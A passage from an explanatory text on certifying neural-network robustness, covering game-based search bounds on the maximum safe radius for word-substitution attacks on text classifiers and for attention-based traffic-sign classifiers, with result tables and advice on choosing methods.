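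They kept Monte Carlo tree search for the upper bounds but dropped the two players. The search replaces one word at the first level of the tree and two at the second, and a filter removes replacements of the wrong grammatical type. The lower bounds come from linear bound propagation, which needs no Lipschitz constant.

Some of their results for single words, averaged over 100 texts per collection and divided by the diameter of the embedding space, are:

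| Texts | Embedding (50 numbers per word) | Lower bound | Upper bound | Words with a replacement that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | Keras | 0.055 | 0.986 | 6.0% |
| AG News, news items | GloVe | 0.005 | 0.898 | 22.4% |
| SST, short film reviews | GloVe | 0.007 | 0.646 | 81.1% |
| NEWS, short news items | GloVe | 0.001 | 0.679 | 96.5% |

Words for which the search found no such replacement count as 1 in the upper bound. The IMDB value of 0.986 therefore mostly reflects failed searches. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that long reviews are more robust because the classifier's decision depends on many words.

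The gap between the bounds would remain even if both methods were perfect. The lower bound has to cover every point around a word, including points that correspond to no word, while the upper bound measures the distance to a real replacement word. An adversarial point much closer than any real word would make the radius small, but an attacker could not turn it into text.

If the lower bound for a word exceeds the diameter of the embedding space, no replacement for that word can change the label, whatever the replacement means. La Malfa and colleagues found such words in IMDB reviews with an embedding of 10 numbers per word. Larger embeddings gave much smaller bounds. On SST, the average fell from 0.278 with 5 numbers per word to 0.002 with 100.

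How well the radius reflects meaning depends on the embedding. The Keras embedding is trained on the classification task and tends to group words that indicate the same label. GloVe groups words that appear in similar contexts, so "good" and "bad" can be close together. A small radius in GloVe may therefore mean only that the network distinguishes two words with opposite meanings, as it should. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that distance alone may not be enough for embeddings like GloVe, especially large ones.

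The adversarial examples have the same weakness. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" made a network label the review negative, which looks like an error. In another positive review, replacing "many" with "worst" had the same effect, but a reader might agree with the new label.

### Attention models

*Safety Evaluation of Attention Models for Image Classification Problems* (Zhang, 2022), an undergraduate project at Oxford, adapted DeepGame to networks with attention, which gives some parts of an image more weight than others. Zhang trained three networks on traffic signs: a plain convolutional network, one with self-attention, and one with spatial attention, which is simpler.

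At the original size of 6,912 entries per image, Monte Carlo tree search hardly reached the third level of the tree in an hour. Zhang therefore reduced the images to 24 × 24 pixels, or 1,728 entries, and tested one image from each of the 43 classes. On 41 of the 43 images, the search found adversarial examples for all three networks. The closest adversarial example was for the self-attention network on 20 images, the spatial-attention network on 12 and the plain network on 9.

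This suggests that self-attention did not make the network more robust. But the distances are upper bounds from a random search, and the search may have worked better on that network. Zhang also considers 43 images too few for a statistical conclusion.

The lower bounds are less certain because there was no established method for computing a Lipschitz constant for the attention networks. Zhang assumed that a grid step of τ = 0.01 was small enough and warned that the results may not be true lower bounds. With 1,728 entries and this step, half the diagonal of a grid cell is about 0.21 in L2, so the grid bound would have to exceed 0.21 to give a positive lower bound on the radius itself.

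The project also found that DeepGame's A\* treated a point as new each time it reached that point by a different route. In the two-input network, for example, it would have explored (0.3, 0.4) once after raising x₁ first and again after raising x₂ first. Removing the duplicates gave better lower bounds on several test images in the same 30 minutes.

The other weakness was that Monte Carlo tree search used a shortcut, discarding any step that barely changed the network's output. On the attention networks, this sometimes removed every available step and crashed the program. The two-input network would have the same problem at the original input, since all four first steps leave both scores unchanged. Zhang kept the shortcut but made the search go back and try another part of the tree.

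### When to choose a game search

For a small ReLU network with known weights, a solver is usually the better choice because it also covers the inputs between grid points and can sometimes find the exact radius. For larger networks, bound propagation gives lower bounds without a grid. Wu and colleagues argue that their method can keep improving both bounds and requires only the network's scores and a Lipschitz constant, whereas a solver requires the architecture and all the weights.

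If only the classifier's scores are available, Monte Carlo tree search can find adversarial examples, and each one gives a valid upper bound on the maximum safe radius. Lower bounds are harder because computing a reliable Lipschitz constant normally requires the weights, so a user without them would need a constant proved by someone who has them. Estimating the constant from sampled scores is risky, since a value that is too low can make A\* return the wrong distance.

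A game search is also worth considering for questions about a small feature. If a feature has three entries and each can move up to ten steps in either direction, the grid has only 9,261 points, and a program can evaluate all of them. With a valid Lipschitz constant, the certificates at those points can give a lower bound that also holds between them. A solver can answer the same question by holding the other entries fixed, but it needs the classifier's weights.
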